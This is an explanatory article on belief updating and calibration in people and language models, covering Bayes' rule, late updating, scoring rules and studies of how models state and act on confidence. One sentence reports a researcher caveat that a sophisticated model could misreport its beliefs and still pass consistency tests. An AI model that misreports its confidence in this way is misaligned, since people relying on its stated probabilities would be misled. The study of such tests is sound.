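# How well people and language models update on new evidence and state calibrated confidence

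## What does it mean to update fully and on time, and to be calibrated?

Belief updating means revising one's confidence when new evidence arrives. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of the claims a calibrated person holds with 80% confidence, four in five are true. Psychologists and economists have measured both in people for decades, and computer scientists now measure them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The two are related because stated confidence is usually the result of updating. A doctor who tells a patient "70%" has revised an earlier estimate using test results. If she gave those results too little weight, or has not read the latest one, 70% may be the wrong number to act on.

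All of this requires putting a number on belief, which philosophers call a degree of belief or credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains credences partly through betting. Someone who is 70% confident in a claim should be willing to pay $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Betting also gives a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation would pay $105 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $100, and so would lose $5 whatever happened. But the confidence people state can differ from the confidence they act on. For example, a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a cheap bet on something she is nearly sure of.

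### Bayes' rule with two bags of chips

Suppose an experimenter has two bags. One holds 70% red chips and 30% blue; the other holds 30% red and 70% blue. She picks a bag by tossing a coin, draws a chip, shows it to an observer and puts it back. How confident should the observer be that she is drawing from the mostly red bag?

Before the draw the answer is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. This is the prior, the probability held before the evidence. A red chip comes out of the mostly red bag with probability 0.7 and out of the other with probability 0.3, so it is 7/3 (about 2.33) times more probable if the bag is the mostly red one. That ratio is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

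posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

After one red chip the odds are 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. This is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next draw. A second red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49 to 9, or about 84%. A blue chip would instead have multiplied them by 3/7, returning the probability to 50%. Multiplying is valid here because the experimenter returns each chip, so the draws are independent once she has chosen a bag. Two newspaper stories that reprint the same agency report are not independent, so they should not be counted as two separate pieces of evidence.

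The Bayesian benchmark is the posterior that the rule gives from a stated prior and stated likelihoods. Both inputs have to be stated because the posterior depends on them. An observer who starts at 10% rather than 50%, for example, should be at only 21% after one red chip (1:9 times 7:3 is 7:27). She and the first observer would then disagree by almost fifty points, though neither made a mistake in updating. Bayesians disagree about which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want confidence spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favor some. In the bag task, the coin toss sets the prior at 50%, which is a large part of the task's appeal.

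A correct update can also look wrong when the observer and the experimenter assume different likelihoods. Suppose the observer cannot see the chip and hears its color from an assistant who she believes is wrong one time in five. She would then expect to hear "red" with probability 0.62 if the bag is mostly red and 0.38 if it is not, so her correct posterior after hearing "red" is 62%. An experimenter who knows the assistant is always right would expect 70% and might conclude that she updated too little, even though she updated correctly given her mistaken belief about the assistant.

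### Two multipliers

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and on this scale the prior and each independent piece of evidence add up. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, recommends the scale mainly because it gives a better grasp of how strong a piece of evidence is. With natural logarithms, 50% is 0, every red chip adds 0.85 and every blue chip subtracts 0.85, whatever the current belief. In percentages, the first red chip raises the belief by twenty points, from 50% to 70%, and the second by only fourteen, to 84%, although both chips are equally strong evidence.

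Actual reasoners may give the prior or the evidence the wrong weight. Two multipliers describe this:

posterior log odds = a × prior log odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Here a is the weight on the prior and b is the weight on the evidence. Full updating means both equal 1. The table shows how other values affect a belief when one red chip appears, first for an observer who starts at 50% and then for one who starts at 10%.

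| Reasoner | a | b | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full updating | 1 | 1 | 70% | 21% |
| Too little weight on the evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 15% |
| Too much weight on the evidence | 1 | 1.5 | 78% | 28% |
| Neglect of the base rate | 0.5 | 1 | 70% | 44% |
| Too much weight on the prior | 1.5 | 1 | 70% | 8% |

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) study the same four departures in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, calling them underreaction, overreaction, base-rate neglect and confirmation bias. A red chip should raise the belief, but in the last row the belief falls from 10% to 8%, because overweighting the prior lowers it by more than the chip raises it.

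Under-updating means moving a belief less than the Bayesian benchmark, and over-updating means moving it more. An evidence weight below 1 produces under-updating when the prior has its proper weight. Neglecting the base rate can produce either. In the table it causes over-updating, to 44% when the correct figure is 21%. But an observer with a = 0.5 who starts at 50% and sees two red chips in a row under-updates. She moves to 70% after the first chip, then underweights that new prior when she sees the second, and ends at 78% instead of the correct 84%.

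An observer with a = 1 and b = 0.75 also ends at 78% after two red chips. Only the answers after the first chip (65% for this observer, 70% for the other) distinguish the two. If the prior is even, the answer after a single chip doesn't depend on a, because the log odds of 50% are zero. To detect neglect of the base rate, an experimenter therefore needs an uneven prior or a sequence of draws.

### Late updating

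Late updating means reporting a belief that leaves out evidence that has already arrived. The belief can then be wrong even if the reasoner correctly weighed all the evidence that went into it. Suppose the experimenter has drawn two red chips and the observer has taken account of only one. He reports 70%, but the benchmark is 84%.

An observer with an evidence weight of one half who has counted both chips also reports 70%, since two half-weighted chips add up to one. That report alone doesn't show which fault an observer has. If the second chip is blue, however, the late observer still says 70%, while the half-weighting observer says 50%, which happens to be correct. If the two chips match, waiting also distinguishes the observers, because the late observer will move to 84% without seeing another chip, while the half-weighting observer will stay at 70% until more evidence comes.

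Whether a belief is late depends on when we count the evidence as arriving. If an analyst has not read this morning's newspaper, her beliefs are late relative to what the public knows, but not relative to what she has read. Researchers who study forecasters and markets generally have to measure delay from when the evidence became public, whereas laboratory experimenters control what participants see and can measure delay from when they saw it.

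### Beliefs should not drift predictably

If people update fully and on time, their belief today equals the average of the beliefs they expect to hold tomorrow, weighted by probability. This is called the martingale property, and researchers can test it even when they don't know the right likelihoods. In the bag task, the observer starts at 50%. The first chip is equally likely to be red, which raises the belief to 70%, or blue, which lowers it to 30%, so the average is 50%. The property also holds at the next step. After a red chip, the chance of another red is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The belief then rises to 84% with probability 0.58 or returns to 50% with probability 0.42, which averages 70%.

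Beliefs may move a great deal, but nobody should be able to predict which way they will move on average. If you are sure that next week's news will make you more confident, you should be more confident already. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that political opinion fails this test, because ideological sorting implies that people's beliefs often change predictably, which standard Bayesian accounts of polarization do not allow.

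The faults described above tend to make changes in belief predictable. The observer with an evidence weight of one half is at 60% after one red chip. Her next belief, averaged over the true chances of the next draw, will be nearly 62%, so she tends to keep moving slightly in the same direction. The late observer's belief drifts much more. After two red chips he is still at 70%, and anyone who saw both chips knows that he is about to move to 84%.

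Augenblick and Rabin turn the property into a test by measuring movement and uncertainty. Movement is the squared change in a belief, and uncertainty is p(1−p), which is greatest at 50%. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. On the first draw from the bag, movement is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21, which is also 0.04. A person shows too much movement if she keeps changing her mind without becoming surer, and too little if she becomes very sure with hardly any movement. As Augenblick and Rabin point out, the test cannot detect errors in a step that starts from exactly 50%. A person who ignores every chip and always says 50% also passes, because her belief never moves and her uncertainty never falls.

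### Calibration and resolution

That stubborn observer is also calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency over many claims, so one false claim made at 80% confidence doesn't show that someone is miscalibrated. Over 1,000 rounds of the bag task with one chip each, about 500 rounds show a red chip, and in about 350 of those the bag is the mostly red one. The observer who updates fully says 70% in those 500 rounds, which matches the frequency. The observer who never looks says 50% in all 1,000 rounds, and the bag is mostly red in about 500 of them, so her confidence matches the frequency too, but it adds no information beyond the odds set by the coin toss.

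What she lacks is resolution, the extent to which forecasts separate the events that happen from the events that do not. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the cleanest illustration. Rain falls every second day. One forecaster says 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones; another says 50% every day, which is the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. Both are calibrated, yet only the first is any use to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The point is an old one, which *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits to DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid, writing between 1979 and 1982. (Foster and Hart, like that paper, speak of "refinement" where others speak of resolution.)

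A forecaster can also separate wet days from dry ones perfectly and still be miscalibrated, for example if she says 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day. This fault is less serious, because anyone with a record of her past forecasts can correct it by reading her 75% as 100% and her 25% as 0%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert say more generally that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration, which they call reliability, but cannot improve resolution, which requires knowledge of the weather.

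Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of expertise. It is even weaker because Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, without knowing anything about weather. Foster and Hart conclude that the way to test experts is with the Brier score, which penalizes both poor calibration and poor resolution.

In the bag task, an observer who starts from the correct prior and updates fully on every chip is calibrated after any number of draws, and her resolution improves as she sees more chips. If she ignored the chips and kept reporting the prior, she would still be calibrated, but her resolution would not improve.

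### Language models, and what counts as a belief

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, which covers all training after that stage, developers typically train the model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, human ratings or an automatic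 check supply a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reasoning models have learned in post-training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The difference that matters for calibration is that pretraining scores the model's probabilities directly, whereas much of post-training scores only the answer the model produces.

A model's answers can change in two ways. Further training changes its weights, which affects its answers in every later conversation. New text in its context (the question, any attached documents, the conversation so far) affects its answers only while that text is present. Suppose a company's chief executive resigns a month after a model's training ends. If someone then asks who runs the company, the model will probably give the old name, which is late measured from when the news became public. With a news article about the resignation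 in its context, the model may give the new name, but it will go back to the old one in the next conversation if the article isn't there. If the model still favors the old name with the article in its context, the fault is closer to under-updating.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a simple argument that models have beliefs, which is that they seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. It adds that carrying information is not enough, because a belief is an internal state that is correct only if it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the state helps produce the model's output. According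 to *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), researchers who attribute a credence to a model are attributing the same kind of mental state that people have, and if models have no such states, all those attributions are mistaken.

"Belief" here means the probability that a person or a system reports or acts on. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs in a fuller sense. Measuring calibration requires only reported probabilities and a record of what happened, and calculating the Bayesian benchmark requires only a stated prior and stated likelihoods.

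## How is confidence measured in people and in language models?

Researchers measure confidence by asking for it or inferring it from behavior, because they can't observe it directly. Different methods can give different numbers for the same person or model, so whether people or models appear overconfident depends partly on the method.

### Asking people

In one common format, a person chooses between two answers and says how likely her choice is to be right. Asked whether Rome or New York is farther north, she might say "Rome, 70%". The percentage runs from 50% to 100%, because anyone who thinks her answer is less than 50% likely should have picked the other one. Someone who is purely guessing should say 50%. She can't go lower, so any error she makes, such as saying 55% or 60%, is toward overconfidence.

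A researcher can also present a single claim and ask for the probability that it is true, from 0% to 100%. This suits forecasts and the bag task, where the respondent has not chosen an answer. For a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, researchers often ask for an interval that the respondent is 90% sure contains the true value. Nine in ten of those intervals should contain it. Researchers also have to consider the width of the intervals, because a person can reach exactly 90% by giving nine that are far too wide for every one that is far too narrow.

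### Paying for honest reports

Economists often pay people for accurate probabilities, and the payment rule has to give people the highest expected earnings when they report what they believe. Paying a respondent $1 times the probability she gave to the actual outcome fails because it rewards exaggeration. If she believes a claim is 80% likely and says so, she expects to earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 cents. If she says 100%, she expects 80 cents.

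A proper scoring rule is one under which the honest report has the best expected score. Squared error works. For someone who believes p and reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular version called the binarized scoring rule, which turns squared error into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Because there is only one prize, people should maximize their chance of winning it whether they avoid risk or seek it. For an $8 prize, students reported how likely it was that a randomly selected urn was the red one rather than the blue one. The table shows what different reports earn, with the last column calculated for a true chance of 80%.

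| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance if red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honest reporting scores best, but lying about one's confidence by ten points lowers the score by only one percentage point. The lie also brings the two outcomes closer together, which some people may like.

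The experimenters told participants the true chance, so for the first guess they only had to repeat a number from the screen. They also told everyone that honest reporting gave the best chance of winning the prize. Among students who saw the winning chances for each possible report, 41.5% of first guesses were wrong, compared with 21.7% among students who didn't see them. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the error rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the informed students' errors tended toward the middle. One of them explained that answering 50% meant a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened. A calculator that combined the two columns of winning chances removed the pull toward 50%, so the errors seem to have come partly from difficulty with the arithmetic.

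Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the bias toward the center in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, but they reanalyzed the original data rather than testing new participants. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

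In studies of updating, a pull toward 50% in people's reports looks just like under-updating. Suppose an observer has seen two red chips and correctly believes 84%, but reports 75% to even out her chances of winning. An experimenter who treats the report as her belief will calculate an evidence weight of about 0.65, even though she weighed the evidence correctly. Danz and his coauthors found the same reporting pattern when participants had to update on draws from the urn.

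### Reading confidence from a model

It is unclear what would count as a reward for a language model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is hard to justify assuming a model has particular preferences, and hard to offer it a credible incentive. They told models that squared error would determine their score. The probabilities reported by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they do when the same prompt is run twice. Those reported by Llama-4 Scout, a smaller model, changed much more.

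What researchers can do with a model, and not with a person, is look at the probabilities behind its words. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

Here xᵢ is the logit of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and τ is the temperature, normally 1. To measure token-probability confidence on a question with options a and b, researchers can read the model's probabilities for "a" and "b" immediately after the words "My answer is:".

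If those probabilities are too extreme, a higher temperature makes them more moderate. In temperature scaling, researchers find the temperature τ that brings confidence closest to accuracy on a separate set of questions with known answers, then use it on new questions. With two options, this divides the log odds by τ. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a τ of 3.3 worked best for Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions about the latitude of cities. That value lowers a raw probability of 96% to 72% without changing the model's preferred answer.

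Token probabilities are a limited measure of confidence because they apply to the next token, not the claim. In free text, a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", though both give the same answer. The problem is worse when a model reasons before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, noticed that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", that sentence heavily influences the probability of the final "C". That probability then reflects little of any doubt earlier in the reasoning. Some companies also don't release token probabilities.

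The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. This verbalized confidence can be collected from any chatbot, and the question can cover the whole answer, however the model words it. But the reply is also generated text, which post-training may have distorted. It may also hardly vary from question to question. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that the small model Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions.

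Researchers can also ask a model the same question ten times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and use the share that agree as the confidence. This takes ten times as much computation, and if the answers are free text, someone has to decide which ones count as the same. It also misses errors that a model makes consistently. When Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, all ten were wrong on 36% of them, and wherever those ten answers match, this method gives a wrong answer 100% confidence.

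Finally, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to predict whether an answer is right. A probe can pick up information that doesn't appear in the model's text. It requires access to the model's internals and many questions with known answers, and it may not work on other kinds of question. Yamin and colleagues also worry that the known answers bring in outside information, which makes it hard to call a probe's output the model's own belief.

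### Does a model act on the confidence it states?

If a stated probability reflects a belief in the sense used here, it should help predict what the model does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the model's confidence is c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average, so answering is worthwhile only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when the penalty is 1 point, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100.

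Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put such penalties in prompts and found that models almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 or more, but only 26% of its decisions at those penalties were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers themselves applied the formula to the stated confidence, all ten models tested on the exam lost fewer points, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not acted on.

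*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found a much closer connection between confidence and behavior. The researchers measured four models' confidence on 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The models tended to decline questions on which their confidence had been low. To test whether confidence caused this behavior, the researchers shifted Gemma 3 27B's activations toward the pattern typical of high-confidence answers, and the model declined less often. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction made it decline more often. Token-probability confidence and verbalized confidence each helped predict which questions a model would decline, and the activations contained information about confidence that neither measure fully captured.

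Differences in the prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Later in the experiment, they told the models exactly how confident to be before answering. Wang and colleagues' models had to work out that threshold from the penalty for errors. A model's confidence can influence whether it declines to answer even if the model doesn't become more cautious when the penalty rises.

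Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probabilities include all the relevant information revealed by its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, and 30 of them are ill. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60, the diagnoses contain information that the 30% left out. The researchers ran this kind of test on four medical tasks with four model set-ups, and all 16 combinations failed. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, though, knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by only about 5% or 6% on average, and some of these estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Llama-4 Scout, the reduction was 15%.

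The most favorable evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, some about probability and others calling for a decision. They checked whether one number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. This number predicted the most capable models' answers well, and a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models did worse, and many acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the same decision as a bet.

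Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass tests like these. A model may also have no single level of confidence to measure, because its answer can change from one run to the next. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before stating a probability, about half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on the reasoning that preceded them.

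### Scoring confidence

We can score confidence levels once we know which answers were right. Suppose someone answers 100 questions. She is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and 60% confident in each of the other 40, of which 28 are right. Her accuracy is 80% in the first group and 70% in the second.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

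ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. In the example, both gaps are 0.10, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

Signed overconfidence keeps the direction of the error:

overconfidence = average confidence − overall accuracy

Her average confidence is 0.78 and 76 of her 100 answers are right, so her overconfidence is only 0.02. She is too sure of her confident answers and not sure enough of her hesitant ones, and the two errors nearly cancel. Someone who saw only the 0.02 might think she was well calibrated, and the ECE of 0.10 alone wouldn't show whether she was overconfident or underconfident.

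The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Hers is 0.19. When every answer in a group has the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (nₘ/N)(confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ)², a measure of miscalibration. Hers is 0.01.
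- Resolution is Σ (nₘ/N)(accuracyₘ − overall accuracy)², which is large when the groups differ a lot in accuracy. Hers is 0.0024.
- Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), here 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824.

If she had said 76% every time, her reliability and resolution would both have been zero and her Brier score would have been 0.1824, slightly better than the 0.19 she got. Her confidence contained some information, but too little to make up for the miscalibration. If she had kept the two groups but relabeled them 80% and 70%, her score would have fallen to 0.18.

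The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores across sets of questions. If 5% of events in some category happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything else about the events.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, there are 76 × 24 = 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 576 of them and the two tie in 912, so AUROC is (576 + 912/2)/1,824, or 0.57.

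Relabeling her two groups as 80% and 70% would bring ECE to zero but leave AUROC at 0.57, because the answers would stay in the same order. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't change AUROC on two-option questions. It can with more options, because a new temperature may change how the questions rank by top probability.

AUROC is convenient for comparing ways of reading confidence because they don't have to share a scale. On Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli measured 0.55 for verbalized confidence, 0.70 for a measure based on token probabilities, and between 0.62 and 0.84 for probes, depending on where in the model they read activations. Repeated sampling scored 0.999, but Cacioli counted how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key, so that figure is a misleading guide to how well agreement among samples would perform. These results come from one small model, and the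 ranking may differ elsewhere.

### What can distort these scores

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If we put all 100 answers from the example into one bin running from 50% to 100%, the opposite errors cancel and ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.02. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for reports of exactly 100%. Fewer errors cancel in narrower bins, but each bin holds fewer answers.

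Even perfect calibration looks imperfect when it is measured on few answers. Suppose each of a person's answers has exactly an 80% chance of being right, and she says 80% every time. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy will average about 0.10 over ten answers and about 0.01 over 1,000, purely by luck. Because ECE takes absolute values, chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out, so small samples push ECE upward. In the worked example, if the true success rate in the 60% group were 60%, chance alone would still produce 28 or more right answers out of 40 about one time in eight.

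Rounding loses information as well. In Michael and colleagues' test on life expectancy, 91% of the confidence reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. A few points may not matter near 50%, but going from 95% to 99% raises the odds from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. Rounding also creates ties, which limit AUROC, and puts many reports exactly on the edge between two bins, where an arbitrary convention decides which bin they join.

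The choice of questions can reverse the result. In the life-expectancy test, models are given a person's sex and minimum age, guess the age at death, and estimate the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US government life tables, so the comparison doesn't depend on luck. When the guess had to be within one year, models averaged 34.2% confidence, but the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, but the actual probability was 92.0%. A test would show severe overconfidence with only one-year questions and underconfidence with only 20-year questions. With one-third one-year questions and two-thirds 20-year questions, it would show almost no signed overconfidence because the errors would nearly cancel.

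Researchers also change the mix of questions when they discard answers. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut their set of law-school logic problems from 230 to 86. If models fail to give usable answers mainly on hard questions, the remaining set will be easier than the original. Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 cases in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their scoring could not turn those words into a number.

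## How does partial or late updating make stated confidence unreliable?

Underweighting evidence and receiving it late make stated confidence unreliable in different ways. An observer who underweights evidence states the wrong probability, though her reports may still separate strong claims from weak ones. If her only problem is that evidence always reaches her a little late, the probability she states can match the long-run frequency exactly and still be far off in a particular case.

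### One chip, different evidence weights

Suppose one bag now holds 80% red chips and the other holds 80% blue. The coin toss still makes the bags equally likely, and a single chip points to the right bag 80% of the time, so its signal strength is 80%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so an observer with evidence weight b ends with odds of 4ᵇ to 1 in favor of the bag with mostly that color.

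As long as she gives the chip some weight, she favors the matching bag and is right 80% of the time. Only her stated confidence q depends on the weight, and her Brier score is

0.16 + (q − 0.8)²

The second term is the cost of miscalibration.

| Evidence weight | Stated confidence | Share right | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 80% | −27 points | 0.230 |
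| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | −13 points | 0.178 |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | +14 points | 0.180 |

As the weight falls from 1 toward zero, the calibration error grows toward 30 points. An observer with a weight of 0.1 still leans slightly toward the matching bag, but her 53% claims come true 80% of the time. At exactly zero the error vanishes, because she then reports only the odds set by the coin toss.

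A researcher can't tell from perfect calibration whether someone took full account of the evidence or none at all. The Brier score does distinguish the two, since it gets steadily worse as the weight given to the evidence falls from 1 to 0. But it doesn't show the direction of the error, because halving the weight and doubling it worsen the score by almost the same amount.

A reader can easily correct the half-weighting observer's error by treating her 67% as 80%. Foster and Hart prove that a version of this correction works as forecasts come in. It replaces each forecast with the share of earlier occasions on which the event happened after that same forecast.

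Adjusting stated confidence to match past accuracy fully corrects the error only when the cases are alike. Suppose the observer who gives new evidence half its proper weight also judges some claims that start at 67% and on which no new evidence arrives. She says 67% for those, correctly, and also for the claims that should be at 80%. If the two groups are equally large, about 73% of the claims she puts at 67% are true. Changing every such report to 73% makes her calibrated overall, but 73% is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

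### Calibration without knowledge

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) call a forecaster who states the base rate every day "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who knows the base rate. This forecaster has to know the base rate, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomize can guarantee long-run calibration without knowing it.

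Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Each day Nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks a probability of rain from the list 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. Her loss is her calibration error. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy in advance, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest number on her list, which keeps her expected error small if k is large and the game is long. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomize in a game like this one can guarantee herself as good an average result without knowing the opponent's strategy in advance. So some randomized way of forecasting must do just as well when Nature announces nothing, even if the forecaster knows no meteorology.

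The randomizing is essential because an adversary who controlled the weather and could predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then miss the observed frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points.

In the bag task, a forecaster who can't see the chips can't expect a Brier score better than 0.25, however well calibrated she becomes. Ignorant forecasters can pass other kinds of tests too. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni showing that if a test reaches a verdict in finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it. The theorem applies to a forecaster judged alone, so comparing two forecasters' scores on the same events can still reveal that one of them knew more.

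### One chip behind

Now let the experimenter draw two chips, returning the first before drawing the second. A late observer has counted only the first, so she reports 80% for the bag that matches it. Over 1,000 rounds, on average, this happens:

| Second chip | Rounds | Rounds in which the first chip was right | Correct confidence | Late report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same color as the first | 680 | 640 | 94% | 80% |
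| Other color | 320 | 160 | 50% | 80% |
| All rounds | 1,000 | 800 | 80% on average | 80% |

Her 80% claims are true 80% of the time, so the delay hasn't hurt her calibration at all. It has cost her resolution. An observer who counts both chips has a Brier score of 0.118, compared with 0.160 for the late one. The difference is the average squared distance between the late belief and the current one:

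0.68 × 0.14² + 0.32 × 0.30² ≈ 0.042

Augenblick and Rabin call this movement. On average, a late reporter's score is worse by exactly the movement she has missed. In the bag task, that loss shrinks as evidence builds up. Missing the first chip worsens the score by 0.09, missing the second by 0.042 and missing the third by 0.033.

DeGroot and Fienberg report a theorem that explains why a forecaster who updates late can still be calibrated. One calibrated forecaster is at least as "refined" as another when the other's forecasts behave like averages of the first's, as the late 80% is an average of 94% and 50%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states more generally that a forecast is calibrated if and only if it is the correct probability given some set of information. That set need not include everything the forecaster has seen or everything the public knows.

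The same thing happens in bank risk management. A bank may estimate its value at risk, for example the loss that its portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. The standard check is to count how often losses exceed the estimate. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, point out that a correct model of the long-run distribution of losses passes this check, and so does a correct model that also follows recent market conditions. They prove that, under a suitable scoring rule, the correct forecast that uses more information has the better expected score, unless the extra information never changes the forecast.

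### Who can rely on a late report

Someone who sees only the late report can safely act on it. Foster and Hart (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proper Calibeating*. If forecasts are calibrated, a person who always takes the best action for the stated probability has no regret in the long run, meaning she could not have done better by consistently treating "80%" as some other number. This holds for every decision with bounded stakes.

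The late observer's 80% confidence stops being safe to bet on when other people have seen evidence she hasn't used. Suppose a $70 ticket pays $100 if the first chip was right. If she could buy one in every round, she would gain an average of $10 per ticket. But a seller who has seen the second chip knows that the ticket is worth $94 when the chips match and $50 when they don't. He will sell only when they don't match, so she will lose an average of $20 per ticket. A patient faces a similar problem if her doctor's 80% estimate leaves out a test result that came back negative this morning, even if 80% is right on average across all patients.

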